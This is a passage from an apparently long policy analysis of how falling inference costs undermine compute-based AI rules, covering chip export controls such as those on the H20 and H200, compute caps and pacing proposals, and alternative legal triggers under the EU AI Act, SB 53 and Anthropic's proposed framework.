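A developer can also use cheap inference to improve the next model, since reinforcement learning and synthetic data both require a great deal of it. Ord argues that developers could combine extra inference and training in a repeating cycle, known as iterated distillation and amplification:

1. Amplify a model by giving it much more inference per task, so that it produces better answers than it could at once.
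2. Train a new model to give answers of that quality without the extra inference.
3. Amplify the new model in turn, and repeat.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. Its neural network started with no knowledge of the game. To choose each move, a search program ran the network thousands of times to look ahead, and it played far better than the network alone. After every 25,000 games of self-play, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and who had won. Using the improved network then made the search better too.

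After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it reached a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional. So training had turned a great deal of slow search into quick judgement, but not all of it, since search still added more than 2,000 points.

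A language model could follow the same path if its developer trained it to answer immediately as well as it previously could after long reasoning. But Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming often allow similar checks, but essays don't, and a model trained on answers that only look good could learn to repeat their mistakes. Ord lists several ways the cycle could fail, such as levelling off quickly or needing a larger model at each step. He adds that, as of October 2025, no lab had visibly made it work for language models.

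Some indirect evidence suggests that developers are moving in this direction. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to generate training data for o3. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that makes best use of their training compute. Epoch AI reports that the amount of training data per active parameter in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Small models with a lot of training take little compute to run, which suits a developer that wants to generate large amounts of data.

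They also suit a developer with many customers, so these trends would have appeared without any such cycle. Ruiloba Portilla's other evidence is that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. That factor ranged from 27 to 32,000 depending on how he combined the results, and it reflects new models and prices as well as serving methods. He accepts that the cycle isn't visible in his data. The evidence shows that generating training data has become much cheaper, but not that the cycle produces lasting improvement.

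xAI's experience with Grok 4 is another reason for caution. The company reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, yet Ord thinks this didn't significantly improve the model's performance.

### What happens to the training count when a run finishes sooner?

Faster decoding speeds up only part of such a run. On the cluster of 1,000 chips, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 might write a trillion tokens in each round and then train on all of them. At two operations per active parameter per token, the writing takes 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The training takes three times as many, 2.2 × 10^23, but uses the chips much more efficiently. The writing takes 6.3 days, and the training takes 5.1 days if the chips reach half their rated speed.

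| | Original software | Writing three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6.3 days | 2.1 days |
| Training | 5.1 days | 5.1 days |
| Whole round | 11.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Compute per round | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Rounds in a year | 32 | 50 |
| Compute in a year | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Tripling the speed of writing makes the whole round 1.6 times as fast. On a busy cluster, speculative decoding makes writing 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, which would shorten the round by only 9 to 21 per cent. It might help more towards the end of each batch of attempts, when only the longest are still running and the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. Developers can also run the two stages independently, so that neither waits for the other. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes how the Chinese company Z.ai did this with data generation and training, which the company says raised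 throughput and allowed more rounds of reinforcement learning.

If the developer uses the time saved to run more rounds on the same model, the extra compute counts toward the training total, at least under European law, which includes compute used to generate synthetic data. In this example, a year of rounds would take the model past the European threshold with the faster software but leave it just short with the original software. Neither total includes the compute used to build the starting model.

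If the developer stops after the same 32 rounds, the FLOP total doesn't change, but the model is ready after about 230 days instead of a year. At $2 per chip per hour, each round costs about $350,000 instead of $550,000. A regulator who sees only the FLOP total can't detect either saving. The total could even rise while the run gets shorter. If speculative decoding used 1.5 times as much arithmetic per finished token, the compute per round would rise by about 12 per cent.

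A shorter run also leaves less time to react. The AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission. In that time, the developer could complete just over one more round with the original software and almost two with the faster software.

Cheaper inference may matter most in work that never becomes part of a released model. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its computing power for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers, according to media reports that Epoch AI analysed. Faster generation lets researchers try more training recipes with the same chips and keep the best one. That recipe improves the final model, but the compute used to test the others may not count towards the model's total.

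## What happens to chip controls and compute caps when inference gets cheaper?

Some rules limit computing hardware or its use, whether or not a particular training run takes place. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and several researchers have proposed caps on how much computation AI companies may do. Chip controls affect inference as well as training because the same chips can do both. But a limit on chips doesn't limit how much output each chip produces, which increases as serving software improves.

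### How export controls measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. The main measure is now total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

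An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same figure. BIS also limits performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, so that a buyer can't get around the rule with many small chips.

Both measures describe arithmetic, so they suit training and prefill better than decode, which memory bandwidth usually limits.

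### NVIDIA's H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market by reducing the H100's arithmetic speed and keeping its memory fast. Tom's Hardware puts the H20 at 3.3 to 6.69 times slower than the H100 in AI workloads, but gives its memory bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Before the H20 went into mass production, SemiAnalysis reported that it was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

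A calculation for Llama 3 8B, with 100 conversations of 4,000 tokens each, shows the source of that advantage and when it disappears. It uses the largest gap in arithmetic speed, 6.69 times, and assumes that the chip reads memory and does arithmetic at the same time. For speculative decoding, it assumes that 80 per cent of guessed tokens are accepted and ignores the time spent drafting them.

| | H100 | H20 |
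|---|---|---|
| Time to read a 1,000-token prompt | 16 ms | 107 ms |
| Tokens written per second, ordinary decoding | 4,800 | 5,700 |
| Tokens written per second, one guess per round | 8,700 | 8,400 |
| Tokens written per second, four guesses per round | 16,200 | 6,300 |

The H20 is about 20 per cent faster than the H100 in ordinary decoding because its memory is about 20 per cent faster. But it has little spare arithmetic capacity for checking guessed tokens, so speculative decoding helps the H100 much more. Measured gains in large batches are smaller than the H100 column suggests, but the H100 should still gain more. A limit on arithmetic therefore restricts inference too, by removing the idle capacity that some serving methods use. Reusing cached prompts has the opposite effect because it lets the H20 skip much of the prefill, its main weakness.

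In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued that the US government should block the shipments. IFP reasoned that the controls dated from a time when inference played little part in developing frontier models, whereas developers now used it for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long reasoning. It proposed making memory bandwidth a criterion alongside TPP and performance density.

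It also argued that the order probably broke an existing ban on using such chips in Chinese supercomputers. To comply, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each.

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

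The restriction on H20 sales didn't last long. Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration signalled in late July that it might allow them again as part of a trade truce. By mid-August, NVIDIA was selling the chips with a 15 per cent export fee (Miller, Heim and Schneider, 2025).

### The rules in December 2026

In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. This made it easier to get a license to export the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Regulators therefore accepted IFP's point that bandwidth matters, but they set the bandwidth limit above what the H20 and H200 offer.

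The exporter must meet several conditions, including having an independent American laboratory test the chips. Total exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of its American sales, measured in TPP. Since every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, this in effect limits the number of chips. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that China could buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, with the US government taking a 25 per cent fee. CNAS also points out that the administration can change the policy or approve more exports at any time.

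A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count together. Those already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

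It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. That rule would have given many countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

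By the same conversion, 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, these would take about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so the limit is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, but less of an obstacle to running one. At the efficiency of DeepSeek's 2025 service, 760 H800s, which match the H100 in arithmetic, could write about 70 billion tokens a day. Software that doubled their output would raise this to 140 billion without bringing the data centre any closer to the limit.

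The stated aim of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to keep these companies from using enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The limit restricts how many copies of a model they can run in one place, but that number will grow as serving improves. The number also depends on the chip. IFP explains that the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and better memory. The limit therefore allows about 760 of either chip, although H200s read their memory about 40 per cent faster.

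### Can better software make up for a shortage of chips?

Chinese AI companies say a shortage of chips is the main limit on their progress, according to CNAS. Serving software can ease the shortage for inference, since doubling each chip's output is as useful as doubling the number of chips. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* notes that the same chips can perform very differently in practice depending on how their owner sets them up, and that existing monitoring largely ignores this.

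But the country with more chips can use the same software. In a 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party suggested keeping China's total compute to no more than a tenth of America's. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has ten. If software doubles the output of every chip, China's compute does the work of two units and America's does the work of 20. As Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* puts it, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap" if both sides benefit equally.

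Whether the controls have become weaker depends on their purpose. If the aim is to stop a rival from running 100,000 hacking agents at once, doubling the output of each chip halves the number of chips the rival needs. If the aim is to do more research than the rival, or to have more defensive agents than it has attackers, the important measure is the ratio between the two sides' computing capacity, which hasn't changed.

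The two sides may not benefit equally, though it isn't obvious which would gain more. Anyone can use serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang. A country with large clusters can make better use of expert parallelism, while one moving to new domestic chips can expect big but one-off gains as the chips' software matures, like those seen on AMD's chips.

If neither country added chips and only the country with fewer chips improved its software, closing a tenfold gap would take between three and 13 years at the suggested rate of improvement, a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year. The real gap would be harder to close because US computing capacity has historically grown about threefold a year, according to CNAS.

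Decisions about hardware can affect inference capacity more than a year of improvements to serving software. CNAS estimates that China will make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Importing another 890,000 would raise that year's supply 3.3-fold, and software improvements would take roughly two to seven years to produce the same gain. Actual imports may be much lower, because Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s weren't permitted.

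Controls on memory also affect inference more directly than limits on arithmetic do. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI says their supply is the main near-term limit on how many AI chips China's Huawei can make. Better software makes each Huawei chip more useful, but it can't replace the missing memory.

### A cap on the size of training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a much stricter use of compute limits. Their agreement, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, would stop countries from developing AI far more capable than people until they could do so safely. People could keep using today's beneficial applications. The agreement has three thresholds:

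| Threshold | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10^22 FLOP | A developer must declare the run, get approval and accept oversight |
| Post-training | 10^23 FLOP | The agreement prohibits the post-training run |
| Strict | 10^24 FLOP | The agreement prohibits the training run |

Under these limits, a developer could train another Llama 3 8B, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, only with approval. Another training run as large as the one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would use almost ten times the compute set by the strict threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges fundamental uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model would need.

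If the count toward the 10^23 limit includes the model's practice attempts, faster serving wouldn't let a developer do more post-training. With speculative decoding, the developer could even reach the limit after about 11 per cent fewer tokens, because the method uses extra arithmetic.

If inference became ten times cheaper, negotiators would have to lower the strict threshold for new models to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to offset the change, at the rate of 1.4 that Ruiloba Portilla reports. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful but should allow for such jumps. Existing models are a bigger problem because people could keep running them with ever more inference.

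A cap on training wouldn't stop inference from getting cheaper, because inventing a cheaper way to run a model takes little compute. The Google team that developed speculative decoding, for example, tested it on one chip. Even for training methods, Barnett (2025), a MIRI researcher, found that strict compute caps could have allowed half of the innovations he catalogued.

### A cap on research within each company

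Another approach lets companies keep their chips but limits what they use them for. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested that the US government could require AI companies to spend at least, say, 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast.

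Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could account for its compute. They count GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour, in four steps:

1. The company logs every job with its GPU-hours, type of chip, user and purpose. For inference, it also records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.
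2. It converts different chips to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies the jobs. "Capabilities" work includes training stronger models, experiments with better algorithms, data generation and any internal inference that supports these.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor checks them.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without limits, capabilities work uses 66 per cent of compute, including 2 per cent for answers given to customers, which the company later trains on. With pacing, capabilities work's share falls to 20 per cent, and serving customers uses 51 per cent.

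A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities work covers computation that a training threshold leaves out, such as failed experiments and coding agents that help researchers. It would also keep cheaper serving from freeing up compute for research. In the example without limits, ordinary customers use 19 per cent of the company's compute. If serving them became twice as efficient and demand stayed the same, the company could move half of that compute, or 9.5 per cent of its total, to research. A 20 per cent limit on capabilities work would prevent that shift.

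Cheaper inference would still speed up the research within that 20 per cent. In the earlier reinforcement-learning example, writing practice attempts three times as fast made each round 1.6 times as fast. A company that used its whole allowance on such runs could complete as many rounds as if the limit had risen to 32 per cent. With the more realistic gains from speculative decoding on a busy cluster, the equivalent limit would be 22 to 25 per cent.

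A limit on the share of compute that a company can use for capabilities work also loosens as the company buys more chips. If its total compute tripled in a year, 20 per cent of the new total would equal 60 per cent of the old one, almost as much as the company in the example used for capabilities work without any limit.

### FLOP, GPU-hours or tokens?

Suppose a regulator caps inference at just enough for 100 jobs. The table shows how many jobs the same cap would allow after various improvements, depending on the unit the cap is measured in. The token cap counts every token the model reads or writes, including those in cached prompts.

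| Improvement | FLOP cap | GPU-hour cap | Token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative decoding for one user, 2.8 times as fast | 65 | 280 | 100 |
| Agents' servers share cached prompts, as in Qiao and colleagues' test | about 1,200 | 380 | 100 |
| Weights go from 8 bits to 4, for Llama 3 70B on one H100 | 100 | about 500 | 100 |
| A new model does the same work with half the active parameters | 200 | about 200 | 100 |
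| A new model does the same work with half the tokens | 200 | about 200 | 200 |

A FLOP cap suits training, where serving software hardly affects the count, but it creates odd incentives for inference. A company near its limit would have a reason to turn off speculative decoding, which adds operations, even though it would then need more chips to produce the same answers.

GPU-hours are easier to log, but a cap in GPU-hours allows more work with every serving-side gain in the table. If these gains multiply the work done per GPU-hour by 1.2 to 2 each year, a cap that allows 100 jobs today would allow between about 170 and 800 in three years. The cap would also allow more output if regulators converted between chips by arithmetic speed alone, because an H20 would count as only 0.15 of an H100. A company could then run 6.7 H20s in place of each H100 and, with ordinary decoding, generate about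 eight times as many tokens.

A token cap isn't affected by serving methods, as long as it leaves out the guesses that speculative decoding throws away. But it counts a token from an 8-billion-parameter model the same as one from a frontier model, so a company could switch to a stronger model without using more of its allowance. It also can't limit training experiments, which may not produce any answers.

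A regulator could keep an inference cap in GPU-hours and adjust it using the token counts in the same logs. For example, after the 1.7-fold improvement in the software for serving DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a cap of 100,000 GPU-hours would have to fall to about 59,000 to hold that model's output constant. The regulator would have to compare token counts for the same model, because a company that moved its customers to a smaller model would also produce more tokens per GPU-hour.

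## Which legal trigger would catch a model made stronger by cheap inference?

Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth less than the European threshold, and later improvements cut the cost of running it to a quarter. Improvements in serving software alone might take two to eight years to do this, at the suggested gain of 1.2 to 2 times a year. For a user with a fixed budget and a task where more reasoning still helps, the model would then perform like one trained with about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP did at the old prices. This estimate uses Ruiloba Portilla's rate, at which 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute substitute for one order of magnitude more training compute. Rates from 2 down to 0.66 give between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. All these figures are above the European threshold and below the Californian one, but the training compute counted under the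 law is still 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Caparelli Piochi calls this problem "threshold decoupling" in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Ord also described the problem. The poster's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. R1 shows that a model below the European threshold can compete with the best of its time. It is weaker evidence about inference, because OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute and R1 owes part of its ability to reinforcement learning, which European law counts as training.

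Lawmakers could change the trigger in at least six ways. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which sets out SB 53's yearly review, offers three tests for comparing them: whether a developer can know early if the law covers it, whether outsiders can verify this, and whether the rule is simple.

| Trigger | Known early? | Simple? | Can outsiders check? | Covers the example model? |
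|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training line at 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the owners of the chips | No |
| Training line that falls each year | Yes, with a fixed schedule | Yes, with a fixed schedule | Partly | Yes, if it applies to models already in use |
| Count that includes expected inference | Yes for a declared maximum, no for actual use | No | With access to logs, but not for downloaded copies | Yes, with a suitable formula |
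| Capability test | No | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes, if the test allows enough inference |
| Company revenue or spending | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only if the developer is large |
| Number of users | No | Mostly | Partly | Only if it becomes popular |

### A lower training line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that US federal law should cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if they also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

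In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of a post in which he wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that rules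 meant for the most advanced systems would impose costs on small firms and independent developers that richer rivals could absorb more easily.

This objection is stronger against a 10^25 threshold alone than against Anthropic's framework. A startup that earns $20 million a year and spends $100 million on research is far below both financial limits, so it would have no duties under the framework however much compute it used. The comparison with 10^27 also applies only to the largest training runs, since McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26.

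But Sacks has a point, because the compute condition will eventually exclude fewer developers as training gets cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run cost only about $7 million. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 foundation models will have passed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Small developers will then have to rely mostly on the financial limits for protection, and Anthropic would raise its revenue limit only in line with inflation.

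Europe has used the 10^25 threshold for longer. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission hadn't committed to one.

A 10^25 threshold does well on two of California's tests, since a developer can calculate its planned compute with a short formula. Outside checks are harder when a developer uses its own data centres, because no cloud company can confirm the figure. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI policy in New York, warn that a rule may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

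The example model escapes the threshold because it is 2 × 10^24 FLOP below it. But if a large developer also has a bigger model, the framework covers the developer, whose regular risk reports must discuss every model it offers to the public, including the example model. This is an advantage of placing duties on developers as well as on individual models.

### A line that falls each year

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the company's proposed criteria at least once a year.

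Suppose regulators want the line to keep pace with falling running costs. If costs fall by a factor of s each year, and replacing one order of training takes r orders of inference, then

line after t years = starting line / s^(t/r)

If running costs halve every year and r is 1.4, a line of 10^25 FLOP falls to 6.1 × 10^24 after one year. The example model is then above it. After three years, the result depends heavily on both rates:

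| Orders of inference per order of training | Running costs fall 1.2 times a year | Running costs fall 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| 1.4 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |

All six lines would cover the example model, but the highest is about 18 times the lowest, which would also cover Llama 3 8B.

Better training methods would justify lowering the threshold further, but how fast they improve is also uncertain. In the studies Tadepalli used, estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.1 to 2.7 times, which compounds to 1.3 to 20 times over three years. With both adjustments, regulators could defend any threshold from about 5.7 × 10^24 down to 2.2 × 10^22. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run at the lower figure would cost about $15,000. Companies and regulators would have good reason to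 argue every year over which rate to use.

Legislators could avoid the yearly fight by writing a schedule into the law, such as halving the threshold every two years. The rule would be almost as simple and predictable as a fixed number, because developers could look up the threshold for any future date. On that schedule, a threshold that started at 10^25 and fell steadily would reach the example model after about eight months. But the schedule could fail to match the real rate of progress, and it would cover new models that gain nothing from extra inference.

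The current threshold would also have to apply to models already in use. If the law used the threshold in force when a model was trained, it would never cover the example model, which became cheaper to run only after training.

Supporters of compute thresholds disagree about whether the threshold should fall. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, favours a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. This makes sense if the aim is to look for new dangers, which the article expects to appear first in the largest models. But if the aim is to track a particular ability, such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon, the threshold has to fall as that ability requires less compute.

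SB 53 fits the first aim better, because it calls for a definition that covers models "at the frontier" of AI development. If leading models take 10^27 FLOP to train, even the example model's effective compute of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 45 times smaller, so the state's reviewers could reasonably leave it out of the definition.

A version of SB 1047 avoided choosing a rate. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and those expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with that much. The performance criterion adjusts as methods improve, but someone has to decide which tests establish a match and how much inference a model may use on them. This makes the rule much less simple than a numerical threshold.

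### A count that includes expected inference

Transformer suggests that regulators could consider inference compute as well as training compute. Simply adding the two would work badly, because no single task could push the total over a threshold. If the example model uses 50 billion parameters per token, reasoning for 4 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, one twenty-millionth of its training compute.

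Adding up everyone's use of a model would measure its popularity. A service as busy as DeepSeek's was in early 2025 would bring the example model's total to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about four months. A criminal group that used a billion tokens on an attack would add only 0.001 per cent of the threshold.

A more useful count would treat the inference available for each task as a multiplier:

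effective compute = training compute × (expected budget / reference budget)^(1/r)

If the reference budget is 1 million tokens per task, the expected budget is 4 million and r is 1.4, the example model's effective compute is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it. The regulator would still have to choose the reference budget and a single value for r, although r varies a lot between tasks. On a task where the model has stopped improving, the formula would greatly overstate its ability.

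Caparelli Piochi proposes an "inference budget declaration" that could supply one of the numbers. The developer would declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each call to the model, and support that figure with signed technical specifications and logs that an auditor can check. A developer can choose that maximum before release, so it would know early whether the formula covers its model.

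The declared maximum may not change when a model gets cheaper to run. If the example model's customers could always set a budget of 4 million tokens but few could afford it, the declaration would be the same before and after the price fell. A count based on the maximum would cover the model from its release, while a count based on actual use would cover it only after customers started buying more tokens. Using the maximum is safer if the concern is a few determined, wealthy users.

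A limit on each call also doesn't limit an agent, which can make hundreds of calls during one task, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. For open models, the poster suggests that developers disclose the budget in the model's documentation instead. That may inform users, but anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the budget and run the model for as long as they like.

### A capability test

Article 51 of the EU AI Act already classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools and benchmarks. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense in the US as well if the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

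Bommasani and colleagues compare this kind of rule to the US limit of 100 parts per million for lead in children's products. A laboratory can measure lead directly, but people agree much less about which AI tests are trustworthy enough to decide whether a law applies. According to LexisNexis, the Commission gave low priority in 2026 to further rules on the criteria for systemic risk.

A test would detect the example model's improvement only if the model were allowed to use more inference. With the same number of tokens, its score would stay about the same. If the rule instead set a budget of $100 per task for every model, the example model could use four times as many tokens after its running costs fell, and its score would rise on tasks where extra reasoning helps.

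Capability tests do poorly on California's first two criteria because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a full assessment of dangerous abilities is complicated. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can't easily follow rules about training data if it learns only after training that they apply. However, outsiders with access to the model can repeat a capability test, which they can't do with a finished training run.

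Transformer's main argument for keeping a compute threshold is that capability tests would hurt small developers. Without another way to choose which models to test, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that obviously pose no danger. Many startups couldn't afford this, though large companies could. Since compute costs money, a threshold mostly selects companies that can pay for the tests.

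Cheaper inference weakens this argument a little. AISI's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 per run on average, so a thousand runs would cost roughly $10,000. A small developer could probably afford such an automated check, though staff, outside experts and tests for biological risks could cost far more. The article also assumed that the most capable language models would still be those trained with the most compute, and McCandlish's disclosure makes that assumption less reliable.

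There is still a good case for using compute as a first filter, because a small developer can easily calculate that its model is far below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar view, but they say that regulators shouldn't use training compute alone, partly because developers are moving more of their compute from training to inference.

### The size of the company

A law can cover every AI developer above a certain size, regardless of which models they build. Anthropic's earlier proposal, described in PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, would have covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it supported exempting startups and smaller companies because they are less likely to develop powerful models.

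A developer can tell from last year's accounts whether such a rule covers it this year. Outsiders can read the accounts of a listed company, and auditors or tax authorities can check those of a private one. The rule is harder to apply to a large technology company that sells AI as part of a search engine or office software, because someone has to decide how much of the revenue comes from AI.

This trigger would cover the example model from the start if a large company developed it, whatever the model's training compute or running costs. It would miss the same model from a small company.

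Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build a very influential model, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by some ordinary measures, such as number of employees. A measure like total revenue would also include huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Anthropic's 2026 version avoids the second problem by counting only revenue and research spending related to AI.

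Spending thresholds also weaken as inference gets cheaper. Suppose a company spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research, including $400 million on inference. If inference becomes four times cheaper, the same research costs $900 million, and the company drops below Anthropic's $1 billion threshold. It would still be covered if its AI revenue were above $500 million, but a company that gives its models away might not earn that much.

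### The number of users

The EU already uses this kind of trigger for online services. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

For AI models, reach is one of several factors that the Commission must consider before it designates a model that isn't above the compute threshold. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of training compute, which the Commission can also estimate from the cost, time or energy of training. The EU AI Act then lists:

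- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- its results on benchmarks, its ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access
- the number of registered end-users

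If the developer of the example model passed on the fourfold saving and the model's European business users grew from 4,000 to 12,000, the presumption of high reach would apply. The Commission would still have to weigh the other criteria before designating the model, because *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment.

User numbers do badly on California's first test because a developer can't know them before release. Transformer objects that they become available too late to prevent harm. Users are easy to count when they all have accounts with the developer, but the developer of an open model may not know who is running it.

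User counts also miss some of the risks that cheap inference increases, because an attacker who runs 10,000 copies of a model counts as one user. The annex's criteria of "scalability" and autonomy are more relevant here. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation, which could matter for models that power agents. But the annex doesn't explain how to measure scalability, and it mentions the cost of training a model but not the cost of running one.

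### Combining the triggers

Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet both its compute and financial conditions. This protects small developers but excludes a large company whose models are all just below 10^25 FLOP. Requiring only one of the two conditions would cover that company, but also every startup that trains a model above that threshold, which is what Sacks fears.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The Act is therefore the only law compared here that could cover the example model without an amendment. But someone would first have to notice that the model had become more capable, and the developer has no duty to announce that the model has become cheaper to run.

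California's reviewers must align their recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as it fits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted Anthropic's conditions, California could end up with them too.

An open model from a small company is the hardest version of the example to catch. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for its training run would have cost about $5.6 million. The company could publish the weights, earn very little and have no registered users, so only a lower compute threshold or a capability test would cover the model. Applying either to the company would conflict with the aim of sparing small developers. A government body could test the model instead, as AISI already does when it measures the hacking abilities of open models.

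## What should developers test and report as running costs fall?

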